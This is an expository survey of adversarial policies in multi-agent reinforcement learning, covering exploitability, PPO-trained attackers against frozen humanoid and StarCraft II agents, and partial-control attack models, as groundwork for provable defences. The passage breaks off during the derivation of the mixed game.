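# Adversarial policies in reinforcement learning: general attack models and provable defences

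## Attacking an agent through another agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more of them. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation. Many of the settings where people have tried such agents, including driving and automated trading, contain other agents. An adversarial policy is a policy that an attacker chooses for one of those other agents to make the trained agent (the victim) do badly. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on simulated robots.

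The attacker changes what the victim observes by acting in their shared environment, without hacking anything. A pedestrian can step into the road, which changes what a self-driving car's camera records, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can send orders to an exchange that appear in a rival's data feed, but cannot rewrite a third party's orders. Gleave and colleagues, who give both examples, argue that most real attackers are in this position.

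### The game and its value

The standard model for several agents in one environment is the Markov game, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on stochastic games. At each step, in state $s$, the victim picks an action $a_\nu$ and the other agent picks an action $a_\alpha$. The victim then receives a reward $r_\nu(s, a_\nu, a_\alpha)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability given by the transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a_\nu, a_\alpha)$, which depends on both actions.

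Write $\pi_\nu$ for the victim's policy and $\pi_\alpha$ for the other agent's. The value is the sum of rewards the victim can expect when these two policies meet, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_\nu(s_t, a_{\nu,t}, a_{\alpha,t})\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Gleave and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The expectation averages over the starting state and the randomness in the policies and the environment.

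Note that $V$ takes two policies. A trained agent has no value on its own, only a value against a particular partner or opponent, and a developer who reports that an agent scores well has measured it against some particular company. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, give the normal company a name: the benign policy is the one the other agent follows when nobody attacks. An attack replaces it with the policy that solves

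$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$$

for the victim as it stands. Game theorists call the solution a best response, the policy that does best against a fixed policy of the other player. (Liu and colleagues also treat an attacker who controls the other agent only some of the time, with an attack budget that fixes how often.)

### What the attacker can touch

Gleave and colleagues assume that the victim follows a fixed policy, because engineers working on safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. The attacker can play against this frozen victim as often as they like and watch its actions, but never learns the weights or internal activations of its network. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same situation for a game company that ships a default computer player, which customers can practise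 against as much as they want.

Papers differ on how much the attacker sees. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) assume that the attacker sees the victim's reward at each step but not its observations, since a game's score is usually visible to both sides. The PATROL paper treats the victim's observations, actions and rewards as public. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the original attack as needing none of the three. The papers agree that the attacker chooses the other agent's actions and cannot alter the victim's inputs, its weights or the transition rule.

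Most other attacks on reinforcement-learning agents tamper with the exchange between agent and environment. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) classifies them by when the attacker intervenes. A state attack changes the environment's state before the victim observes it, while an observation attack leaves the state alone and gives the victim a false observation. An action attack replaces the victim's chosen action, and a reward attack falsifies the reward. Gleave and colleagues also mention attacks on the dynamics, in which the adversary applies an outside force to the victim, changes the friction of the floor, or picks the transition rule itself from a permitted "uncertainty set". An adversarial policy changes only the adversary's own action $a_\alpha$, which is an input to $P$. The victim still gets a true observation, the environment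 carries out the action the victim chose, and $P$ itself stays the same.

The environment's dynamics may still appear to change from the victim's perspective, because the victim only experiences $P$ averaged over the other agent's actions. Liu and colleagues write this averaged transition function as $P_\nu^{\pi_\alpha}(s' \mid s, a_\nu)$. An attacker can change it, but only to one that some policy of the other agent would produce.

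Much of the existing theory of robustness concerns norm-bounded attacks on observations, and it does not carry over to adversarial policies. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that act from images, gives a typical formulation in which the attacker adds a disturbance $\delta_t$ to the observation at each step, subject to $\|\delta_t\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$. This means that no single number in the observation, such as the brightness of one pixel, may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The limit is too tight for an adversarial policy, because an opponent that lies down when it would normally run legitimately causes a large change in the victim's reading of the opponent's joints. It is also too loose, because it lets the attacker change every number independently, including those that describe the victim's own body or a wall.

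A falsified camera image can be compared with the true one, but an attack through another agent's behaviour also leaves no such distance to measure, because what the victim observes is true. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) describes the victim of a falsified observation as acting on $s^\nu + a^\alpha$, its own state plus an injected error, and the victim of an adversarial opponent as acting on the pair $(s^\nu, s^\alpha)$, its own state and the opponent's actual one. Liu and colleagues therefore set no limit on how far the observation may move in a single step.

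### Why the two sides have opposed interests

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss, which is roughly true of a penalty shootout but not of driving. Liu and colleagues model every attack as a zero-sum game "regardless of the initial relationship between the two agents", because once an attacker has taken over the other agent, the rewards its designers gave it no longer matter. The attacker wants the victim's value to be low, which is the same as receiving the negative of the victim's reward, $-r_\nu$, at every step, so the two rewards add up to zero by construction. This applies even to two robots built to carry furniture together, if somebody hijacks one to make the other fail.

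The zero-sum model fits an attacker that cares only about the victim's loss, but a game's official scoring may not reflect that aim. In their 2021 paper, Guo and colleagues point out that designers of real games often give both players the same reward for a draw, or add small rewards during play for natural movement. An attacker that maximises the official score of the agent it controls may collect these rewards without harming the victim. Guo and colleagues therefore train the attacker on the difference between the two players' values. Its own score still counts in that objective, so the zero-sum model fits it only approximately.

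In cooperative settings, it is harder to tell whether a successful attack exposes a flaw in the victim's policy, and the zero-sum model does not remove this problem. Gleave and colleagues kept to competitive games partly because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative one such as driving. If two robots are carrying a sofa upstairs and one puts its end down, no policy will let the other finish the job. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) extends adversarial policies to cooperative teams. The 2025 work on neutral agents objects that when an attack takes over a team member, it is unclear whether the team fails because the adversary misled the others or only because they lost that member's help. Its experiments give the objection some support, since making one member act at random severely increased the failure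 rate. A large drop in value is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the victim's policy unless one also knows how well the best possible victim would have done under the same attack.

### Exploitability

To compare victims one needs a number for how badly each fares against the worst attacker. Liu and colleagues define the exploitability of a victim policy as

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu) = -\min_{\pi_\alpha} V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$$

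where the minimum runs over all attackers the model allows. Lower is more robust. In a game tilted against the victim even the best policy has an exploitability above zero, so the figure means something only next to the lowest one attainable in the same game.

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest example in which all of this can be worked out by hand. The winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a tie. The game has a single state, so a policy is three probabilities, one for each move. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An attacker who always plays paper wins half of the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, so the victim averages $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$ per round.

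| Attacker always plays | Victim playing (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | Victim playing each with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | −0.25 | 0 |
| Scissors | +0.25 | 0 |

An attacker who mixes the three moves gets an average of the rows, which cannot be better than the best single row. So paper is a best response, and the lopsided victim's exploitability is 0.25 per round. The uniform policy is the only one with an exploitability of 0. If the victim plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, its average payoffs against the three pure attackers are $p - s$, $s - r$ and $r - p$. These add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless all three are zero, which happens only when $r = p = s$.

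An adversarial policy can beat its victim and still play badly against others. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper wins on average against a player who chooses rock too often, but anyone who notices can win every round with scissors. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) notes that adversarial policies for the board game Go, trained to beat one particular program, fall short against ordinary human enthusiasts. It traces the weaknesses these policies exploit to self-play, the usual way of training agents for competitive games, in which an agent practises against current or past copies of itself. Self-play does not guarantee an equilibrium in finite training time, and a policy away from equilibrium can be exploited, just as the player who favours rock can be.

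A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies $(\pi_\nu^*, \pi_\alpha^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game this comes to a double inequality, for all $\pi_\nu$ and $\pi_\alpha$:

$$V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha^*) \;\leq\; V(\pi_\nu^*, \pi_\alpha^*) \;\leq\; V(\pi_\nu^*, \pi_\alpha)$$

The PATROL paper bases its defence on this inequality. The right-hand half means that $\pi_\alpha^*$ is the worst attacker $\pi_\nu^*$ can meet, so the victim is guaranteed at least the middle term against any attacker. The left-hand half means that no other victim policy does better against $\pi_\alpha^*$, so no other policy guarantees a higher value. A victim policy taken from an equilibrium therefore has the lowest possible exploitability.

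Liu and colleagues add that a defender does not need an equilibrium, because an equilibrium also requires the attacker to be unexploitable. For example, if the victim in rock-paper-scissors plays each move with equal probability and the attacker always plays paper, the two are not in equilibrium, because the victim would gain by switching to scissors. The victim's policy is still as robust as possible.

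In a game with thousands of states or with continuous movement, nobody can list every possible attacker in a table, so the usual substitute is to train one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes freezing the policy, training an opponent against it with a standard learning algorithm until the opponent stops improving, and reporting how often the opponent succeeds. The success rate against one baseline policy was 0.96 on one side of the game and 0.91 on the other. Gleave and colleagues note that such a result is only a lower bound on exploitability. A failed attack proves very little, since a better attacker may exist.

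### Two kinds of proof

Defences that claim more than a good test record rest on one of two kinds of theorem, and the word "provable" covers both.

Liu and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee for their defence, a training procedure in which the attacker learns much faster than the victim. Over enough training steps, the average exploitability of the victim policies comes within any chosen margin $\delta$ of the lowest attainable, and the number of steps needed grows only polynomially as $\delta$ shrinks and the game gets larger. The proof assumes, among other things, that the policy is stored as a table of probabilities, one for each state and action. A developer can reasonably run a similar procedure on a neural network and stop when the budget runs out, but the theorem does not bound the exploitability of the resulting network.

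A certificate is a computed bound on the loss that any allowed attack can cause to a particular trained policy, however that policy was trained. *CROP* (2021) gives an example for observation attacks. The method runs the trained policy for many episodes with random noise added to its inputs and averages the total reward. It then subtracts one allowance for sampling error and another that grows with the size of the permitted disturbance and the square root of the episode's length. The result is a lower bound, at a stated level of confidence, on the expected reward of the policy run with that noise, though the bound may be too low to be useful.

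The lopsided rock-paper-scissors player shows how a certificate differs from a convergence guarantee. The table above amounts to a certificate that no opponent can win more than 0.25 per round on average against this player. That bound is exact, even though the policy is a poor one. A convergence guarantee would establish that some training method moves towards the uniform policy, but not how far the player currently is from it. A certificate gives an upper bound on exploitability and a trained attacker gives a lower bound, so together they give a range that contains the true value.

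Papers do not always use these terms consistently. Guo and colleagues describe PATROL as giving "certified robustness", but their main theorem is a convergence guarantee. It shows that the training method approaches a Nash equilibrium, up to the error in its value estimate. It does not provide a figure that a user could compute for a particular trained agent.

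## How an adversarial policy is trained against a fixed victim

Finding a strong attacker for a given victim is a reinforcement-learning problem. A frozen victim reacts to the same situation with the same probabilities every time, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The problem would be hard if the victim kept learning, because an attack that worked earlier might stop working.

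### Folding the victim into the environment

Gleave and colleagues make this precise by turning the two-player Markov game into a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent: states, actions, a transition rule, a reward and no other player. Consider one step of the game. The attacker, in state $s$, picks $a_\alpha$. The victim draws its own action $a_\nu$ with probability $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$, and the environment then draws the next state from $P(s' \mid s, a_\nu, a_\alpha)$. The attacker has no say in the victim's draw, so it is just one more source of chance. Averaging over it gives a transition rule that depends on the attacker's action alone:

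$$P_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_\nu, a_\alpha)$$

The reward folds in the same way. For an attacker who cares only about the victim's loss it is

$$r_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = -\sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, r_\nu(s, a_\nu, a_\alpha)$$

For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, integrals replace the sums. A policy that maximises the discounted sum of $r_\alpha$ in this process is a best response to $\pi_\nu$.

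If we treat the rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock as part of the environment, the attacker faces a one-state problem with three actions, of which paper has the highest average reward. An attacker who tries each move a few hundred times will very probably settle on paper without learning the victim's probabilities. The attacker does not need to randomise, because a finite decision process always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state. This is not always true of a game against an opponent who adapts.

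The attacker cannot calculate the best policy, even with perfect knowledge of the game's physics, because $P_\alpha$ contains $\pi_\nu$ and the attacker has no access to the victim's network. The attacker can learn about $P_\alpha$ only by playing. The reduction also requires $s$ to include everything the victim's choice depends on. Some of the victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked have recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The reduction still works if the state includes that memory, but the attacker then has to play without seeing part of the state.

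Gleave and colleagues solved the reduced problem with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used general-purpose algorithm. PPO plays a batch of games with the current policy and estimates an advantage $A_t$ for each action taken, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average in that situation. It then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\alpha(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\alpha^{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

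The ratio $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the old policy's. Clipping removes any benefit from pushing this ratio beyond $1 \pm \varepsilon$ in the favoured direction (Gleave and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.2$), which keeps a single misleading batch from ruining the policy. The algorithm does not refer to a second player.

### The humanoid games

The test bed was a set of two-player games that Bansal and colleagues had built in the robot simulator MuJoCo. In *You Shall Not Pass*, one humanoid tries to run past another to a finish line. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout. In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and the one left standing wins. *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each agent observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, but only the positions of its opponent's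 joints.

Bansal and colleagues had trained the victims by self-play, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a reward only at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

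In *You Shall Not Pass*, the best of five attackers, each trained from a different random seed, won 86 per cent of games against the runner, compared with 47 per cent for the ordinary blocker from self-play. The attacker lies contorted on the ground and never stands up or blocks the runner, yet the runner falls over without being touched. The *Kick and Defend* attacker also stays on the floor, and it did better against the median victim than the best self-play goalkeeper did.

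This trick cannot work in sumo, where a wrestler who lies down loses. The attacker instead learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than ordinary self-play opponents did. The attack performed poorly in *Sumo Ants*.

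### Why lying down works

An opponent on the floor could win because it physically obstructs the victim, or because observing it disrupts the victim's policy. To distinguish these explanations, Gleave and colleagues masked the victim by replacing its observations of the opponent's joint positions with fixed values from a typical starting pose, while leaving the opponent's behaviour unchanged.

| Opponent in *You Shall Not Pass* | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
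|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial policy | 86% | at most 1% |

Masking hurts the runner against an ordinary blocker. Against the adversarial policy, it removes almost all of the attack's effect, so the attacker must be winning through what the runner observes. An ideal Bayesian agent never expects to do worse with more information, but this runner loses most of its games against the adversary because it can see its opponent.

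Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse the victims by running them against one policy that takes random actions and another that exerts no force. Both won less than 1 per cent of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and in sumo. The runner in *You Shall Not Pass* copes with a limp or flailing opponent but not with one particular arrangement of limbs, so an attacker has to search for its weakness. In *Kick and Defend*, the two policies won 30 to 50 per cent of games, so an attacker's high win rate is weaker evidence of such a weakness there.

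The activations inside the victim's network are harder to interpret. Gleave and colleagues recorded them over 20,000 time steps against an ordinary opponent and fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions to them. Activations recorded against the adversarial policy were the least likely under this model. But those recorded against the random policy were only slightly more likely, and the random policy hardly ever wins in most of these games. Unfamiliar activations may be part of how the attack works, but they cannot be enough on their own to make the victim lose. In *Sumo Humans*, even other ordinary opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random policy did, so a detector built on this measure would be unreliable there.

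Gleave and colleagues suspected that the attack gets easier as the attacker controls more of the victim's observation, by analogy with image classifiers, whose vulnerability many researchers have linked to the number of inputs. In the two sumo games, the opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the humanoid's observation and 15 in the ant's, and the attack did much worse against the ants. This is weak evidence, since a four-legged robot is also much harder to tip over than a two-legged one.

 

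### Changing what the attacker optimises

Plain PPO rewards the attacker for winning and gives it no hint about where the victim is weak. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added such a hint. Their attacker also maximises

$$L_{ad} = \|\hat a_\nu^{(t+1)} - a_\nu^{(t+1)}\|_1 - \|\hat o_\nu^{(t+1)} - o_\nu^{(t+1)}\|_1$$

$o_\nu$ and $a_\nu$ are what the victim observed and did in a recorded game, and the versions with hats are what it would have observed and done if the attacker had followed its updated policy one step earlier. The term is large when a small change in the victim's observation causes a large change in its action. Changing the victim's action does not necessarily make it worse, so the full objective, $L_{PPO} + \lambda_t L_{ad}$, keeps the ordinary PPO objective.

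To compute the quantities with hats, the attacker trains two extra networks on its recorded games. One predicts the victim's next observation, and the other, $F$, imitates the victim's policy. The weight $\lambda_t$ changes at every step according to how much the victim's action depends on the attacker at that moment:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{1 + I_t}, \qquad I_t = \big\|F(o_\nu) - F\big(o_\nu \odot (\tilde g \odot M)\big)\big\|_\infty$$

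The mask $M$ blanks out everything in the observation except the features that describe the attacker, and $\tilde g$ weights those features by their influence on the victim's action, which the attacker estimates from the gradient of $F$. If $F$ predicts nearly the same action from these weighted features alone as from the full observation, $I_t$ is small and the extra term gets almost its full weight.

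Over eight training runs, Wu and colleagues' attacker won an average of about 60 per cent of games in *You Shall Not Pass*, against about 50 per cent for plain PPO, and 100 per cent against 90 per cent in a simulated game of Pong. It reached a 50 per cent win rate in *You Shall Not Pass* after 11 million steps, while plain PPO took 20 million. The timing of the extra term appears to matter more than the term itself, since the gain vanished with a constant $\lambda$ and the win rate dropped to about 40 per cent with random importance scores. The attacker needs more information than under plain PPO, because it has to know the victim's observations and actions at every step.

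In their 2021 paper on games that are not strictly zero-sum, Guo and colleagues changed the goal instead, to the value difference $V_\alpha - V_\nu$. With the victim fixed, both values depend only on the attacker's policy. The difficulty is to improve the difference reliably when each batch of games comes from the old policy $\pi$ and not from the new one $\pi'$. Guo and colleagues bound the two values separately:

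$$V_\alpha(\pi') \geq L_\alpha(\pi') - C_1 D, \qquad V_\nu(\pi') \leq L_\nu(\pi') + C_2 D$$

$L_\alpha$ and $L_\nu$ are estimates that use the situations the old policy visited, and $D$ is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. Subtracting gives

$$V_\alpha(\pi') - V_\nu(\pi') \geq L_\alpha(\pi') - L_\nu(\pi') - (C_1 + C_2) D$$

(The paper prints the constant as $C_1 - C_2$, but the two penalties add.) Both sides are equal when $\pi' = \pi$, so a new policy that raises the right-hand side must also raise the difference in values. The algorithm Guo and colleagues ran replaces the penalty with PPO-style clipping and the exact advantages with estimates, so the inequality does not strictly cover it. The algorithm took about 1.4 times as long to run as plain PPO.

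They compared it with their own rerun of the original attack, over six runs per game, and then blinded the victim to the attacker, as in the masking test.

| Game | Mean gain over the original attack (percentage points) | Victim wins or draws, normal | Victim wins or draws, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kick and Defend* | 8.2 | 14% | 94% |
| *You Shall Not Pass* | 24.1 | 26% | 98% |
| *Sumo Humans* | 14.6 | 53% | 67% |
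| *Sumo Ants* | 37.5 (games not lost) | 86% | 87% |
| StarCraft II | 56.9 | 2% | 24% |

In the first two games, the new attacker exploits the same kind of weakness as the old one, only more effectively. In *Sumo Ants*, however, it learned to jump off the arena before the two robots had touched, which the rules score as a draw. Blinding the victim makes no difference because the jump works regardless of what the victim perceives. Gleave and colleagues had changed this rule in their version of sumo, where the same jump would lose the game. The gain therefore comes from a loophole in the scoring and is little evidence about the victim's policy.

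The largest improvement was in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. At its best, the new attacker won an average of 98 per cent of games, compared with 31 per cent for the original attack. Part of that gap may come from a difference in rewards, since the rerun of the original attack apparently received StarCraft's interim rewards for resources and kills, while Gleave and colleagues had rewarded only the final result. The blinded victim still lost about three games in four, so the new attacker seems to win largely by playing well.

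Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to design the attacker's reward. GPT-4o writes four candidate reward functions, and the attacker trains briefly on each. A second instance of the model uses the training statistics to pick the best candidate and returns it to the first for another round; four rounds were enough. The final reward for *Sumo Humans* combines a score for standing upright with one for unbalancing the opponent, and gives the second more weight as the attacker's win rate rises.

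A further stage focuses on critical states, where a bad move by the victim does it the most harm. To find them, an auxiliary policy learns to pick a limited number of moments at which replacing the victim's action with a random one lowers the victim's return the most. In those states, the attacker receives a bonus for changing the victim's action a lot while changing its observation little, similar to the loss of Wu and colleagues. Learning which states are critical seems to require a copy of the victim whose actions the attacker can override, which is more access than the finished attack needs.

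Jiang and colleagues compared the method with the attacks of Gleave and Guo in three of the humanoid games and three highway-driving tasks. They did not compare it with the attack of Wu and colleagues, which is the most similar. In *Sumo Humans*, *You Shall Not Pass* and *Kick and Defend*, the new method succeeded in 65, 85 and 91 per cent of games, compared with 51, 74 and 80 per cent for the Guo attack and 37, 51 and 68 per cent for the Gleave attack. On the highway, it succeeded in 54 to 60 per cent of runs and the older two in 27 to 41 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the reward. The critical-state stage added 3 to 8 percentage points to each attack it followed, including the two older ones.

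### Why self-play leaves these weaknesses

None of the opponents that these victims faced over hundreds of millions of training steps had found the trick. In self-play, an agent meets only the opponents that its training happens to produce. A blocker that goes limp loses almost every game, so a blocker in training has a strong incentive to stay on its feet, and the runner gets little or no practice against one that writhes on the ground. The attacker instead starts from a random network and faces one unchanging runner for 20 million steps, long enough to find a posture that works against that runner and perhaps against little else.

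Gleave and colleagues describe the likely outcome of self-play as a local Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains from a small change to its policy but one of them could gain from a large one. Self-play works best when skill is transitive, meaning that players can be ranked so that higher-ranked players beat lower-ranked ones. Beating your past self is then a sign of progress. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ranking, so a player who always learns to beat its latest copy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The masking test suggests that running and wrestling aren't transitive either, though they seem so because professionals reliably beat amateurs. The normal runner does better than the masked one against an ordinary blocker but far worse against the adversarial policy.

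More self-play of the same kind may not protect a victim much. Guo and colleagues trained attackers against half-trained victims, which won an average of only 18 per cent of games against the finished victims. The attackers still beat the finished victims in 77 per cent of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and 90 per cent in StarCraft II, so the weaknesses they had learned to exploit remained at the end of training.

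### A trained attacker gives only a lower bound

No particular attacker $\hat\pi_\alpha$ can hurt the victim more than the worst possible one, so

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu) \ \geq\ -V(\pi_\nu, \hat\pi_\alpha)$$

If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and we ignore discounting, a runner that loses 86 per cent of its games to one attacker has an exploitability of at least $0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72$. Its exploitability is exactly 0.72 only if the attacker has solved the reduced problem exactly. PPO with a neural network doesn't guarantee an exact solution, because it can settle on a policy that no small change improves, or run out of training steps first.

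The results for *You Shall Not Pass* show how loose the bound can be. Bansal and colleagues released only one runner for this game, and the later papers appear to use it as the victim.

| Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues, best of five runs | 86% |
| The same attack, rerun in the three later papers | just over 50% |
| Wu and colleagues, mean of eight runs | about 60% |
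| Guo and colleagues, mean of six runs | 73% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 85% |

Wu and colleagues attribute their low figure for the original attack to the choice of initial states. Another likely reason is that they report an average, while Gleave and colleagues kept their best attacker. The best attacker is the right choice for bounding exploitability, since a single success proves the weakness exists. By that standard, the newer objectives have gained less than their averages suggest. In a separate test of how well attacks transfer, Guo and colleagues report 89 per cent for their attacker against this victim and 84 per cent for the original attack. The newer methods seem mainly to make a typical training run more likely to find a weakness that a lucky run of plain PPO could already find.

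A failed attack can make a vulnerable victim look robust. Guo and colleagues also trained a StarCraft II attacker purely to minimise the victim's reward, the quantity that defines exploitability. It never won or drew a game. The armies start in opposite corners of the map, and by the time this attacker found the victim's base, the victim had usually built an army strong enough to defeat it. The attacker that was also trained to raise its own score beat the same victim in 98 per cent of games.

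## A general attack model with partial control of the other agent

The attackers described so far choose every action of the agent they have taken over. A real attacker may have only partial control. The crew of a hijacked ship can fight for the helm, for example, and a drone under remote attack may keep returning to its own autopilot. Liu and colleagues model partial control by letting the attacker choose the other agent's action only part of the time. Their formula also describes an attacker who could take over completely but holds back to look normal.

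### Mixing the adversarial policy with the benign one

Write $\beta$ for the benign policy and $\pi_\alpha$ for the adversarial one. In state $s$, the other agent draws its action from the mixture

$$\mu(a_\alpha \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\beta(a_\alpha \mid s) + \epsilon\,\pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s)$$

where the attack budget $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. This amounts to tossing a biased coin at every step. With probability $\epsilon$ the attacker's policy picks the action, and otherwise the benign policy does. The attacker looks for the $\pi_\alpha$ that makes $V(\pi_\nu, \mu)$ as low as possible, so the victim's exploitability becomes

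$$\mathrm{Expl}_\epsilon(\pi_\nu) = -\min_{\pi_\alpha} V\big(\pi_\nu,\ (1-\epsilon)\beta + \epsilon\pi_\alpha\big)$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ there is no attack, and the victim gets the value its developers measured against the benign policy. At $\epsilon = 1$ the attacker has full control, which is the problem Gleave and colleagues solved with PPO. Exploitability never falls as the budget grows, because an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can imitate one with a budget of 0.1 by following the benign policy with probability 3/4 whenever it gets control.

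Take the lopsided rock-paper-scissors victim again, who plays (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and suppose that the benign opponent plays all three moves equally often. Without an attack the victim averages 0 per round, while an opponent who always plays paper brings this down to $-0.25$. With $\epsilon = 0.4$ the attacker still does best to choose paper, but the opponent now plays (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the victim averages

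$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.6 \times (-0.25) + 0.2 \times 0.25 = -0.1$$

The loss is 40 per cent of the full-control loss because this game has only one state. The result also depends on the benign policy. If the normal opponent always played scissors, the same victim would average $+0.25$ without an attack and still average $+0.05$ with one.

In a game with many states, the damage need not be proportional to the budget. Suppose an attack works only if the opponent makes the same odd move twice in a row. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker controls any two given consecutive steps only 1 per cent of the time. The attacker can decline a turn but cannot save it for later, so the model fits intermittent control better than control that is held for a sustained period and then lost. An attack that depends on holding an unusual posture, such as lying contorted on the ground, is probably much less effective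 with these interruptions.

### The link to action-robust learning

The mixture comes from work on a single agent whose actions sometimes go wrong. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, wanted robots that could cope with a sudden push or with a body heavier than the simulated one. In their main model, the agent chooses an action, and with probability $\alpha$ an adversary replaces it. The executed policy is $(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha\bar\pi$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\bar\pi$ the adversary's. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) studies the same model for episodic tasks.

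In Tessler and colleagues' earlier model, the adversary overrides the victim's actions, whereas the attacker in Liu and colleagues' model overrides another agent's actions and leaves the victim's unchanged. Liu and colleagues' model is more general because it can reproduce the earlier one with a second agent that can either "pass" or pick any action available to the victim. If the second agent passes, the victim's action takes effect; otherwise the second agent's does. The benign second agent always passes, so an attacker with partial control of it has exactly the power of Tessler and colleagues' adversary. The attacker can also pass, but passing never hurts the victim more than the worst replacement action would.

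The special case is much easier to solve. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, given what happens afterwards, then one step of the action-robust game is worth

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,Q(s,\bar a)$$

where $a$ is the agent's choice and $\bar a$ the adversary's. The two choices sit in separate terms, so neither player needs to guess what the other is doing at that moment. Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. They also give a procedure for finding it. The agent first solves an ordinary single-agent problem against the current adversary. The adversary then picks the worst action in each state, looking one step ahead, and the two stages repeat. Each round reduces the largest remaining error in the value to at most $\gamma$ times what it was.

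With two agents, the best action for one usually depends on what the other does at the same time. Suppose an attacker in rock-paper-scissors has a budget of 0.4 and a uniform benign policy. A victim who always plays rock loses 0.4 per round on average, while one who randomises uniformly loses nothing on average. Liu and colleagues conclude that Tessler and colleagues' procedure would be inefficient in this two-agent setting, so they train the victim against a faster-learning attacker instead.

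Tessler and colleagues also analyse a second kind of interference, in which the adversary shifts the action, so that the robot executes $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$. If $\alpha = 0.2$ for a car's steering, the adversary has full control on one step in five, on average, under the first model, while under the second the car always steers a fifth of the way towards the adversary's choice. The second model lacks the first model's separate terms, and an agent may need to randomise to do as well as possible. Liu and colleagues' attack budget is of the first kind, a probability of control rather than a limit on how extreme an action may be.

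### An ordinary game with mixed rewards and transitions

Partial control doesn't need a new theory of games, because the coin can become part of the environment. Liu and colleagues define a reward and a transition rule that average over it:

$$r^{\mathrm{mix}}_\nu(s,a_\nu,a_\alpha) = (1-\epsilon)\sum_{b}\beta(b\mid s)\,r_\nu(s,a_\nu,b) + \epsilon\,r_\nu(s,a_\nu,a_\alpha)$$

$$P^{\mathrm{mix}}(s'\mid s,a_\nu,a_\alpha) = (1-\epsilon)\sum_{b}\beta(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_\nu,b) + \epsilon\,P(s'\mid s,a_\nu,a_\alpha)$$

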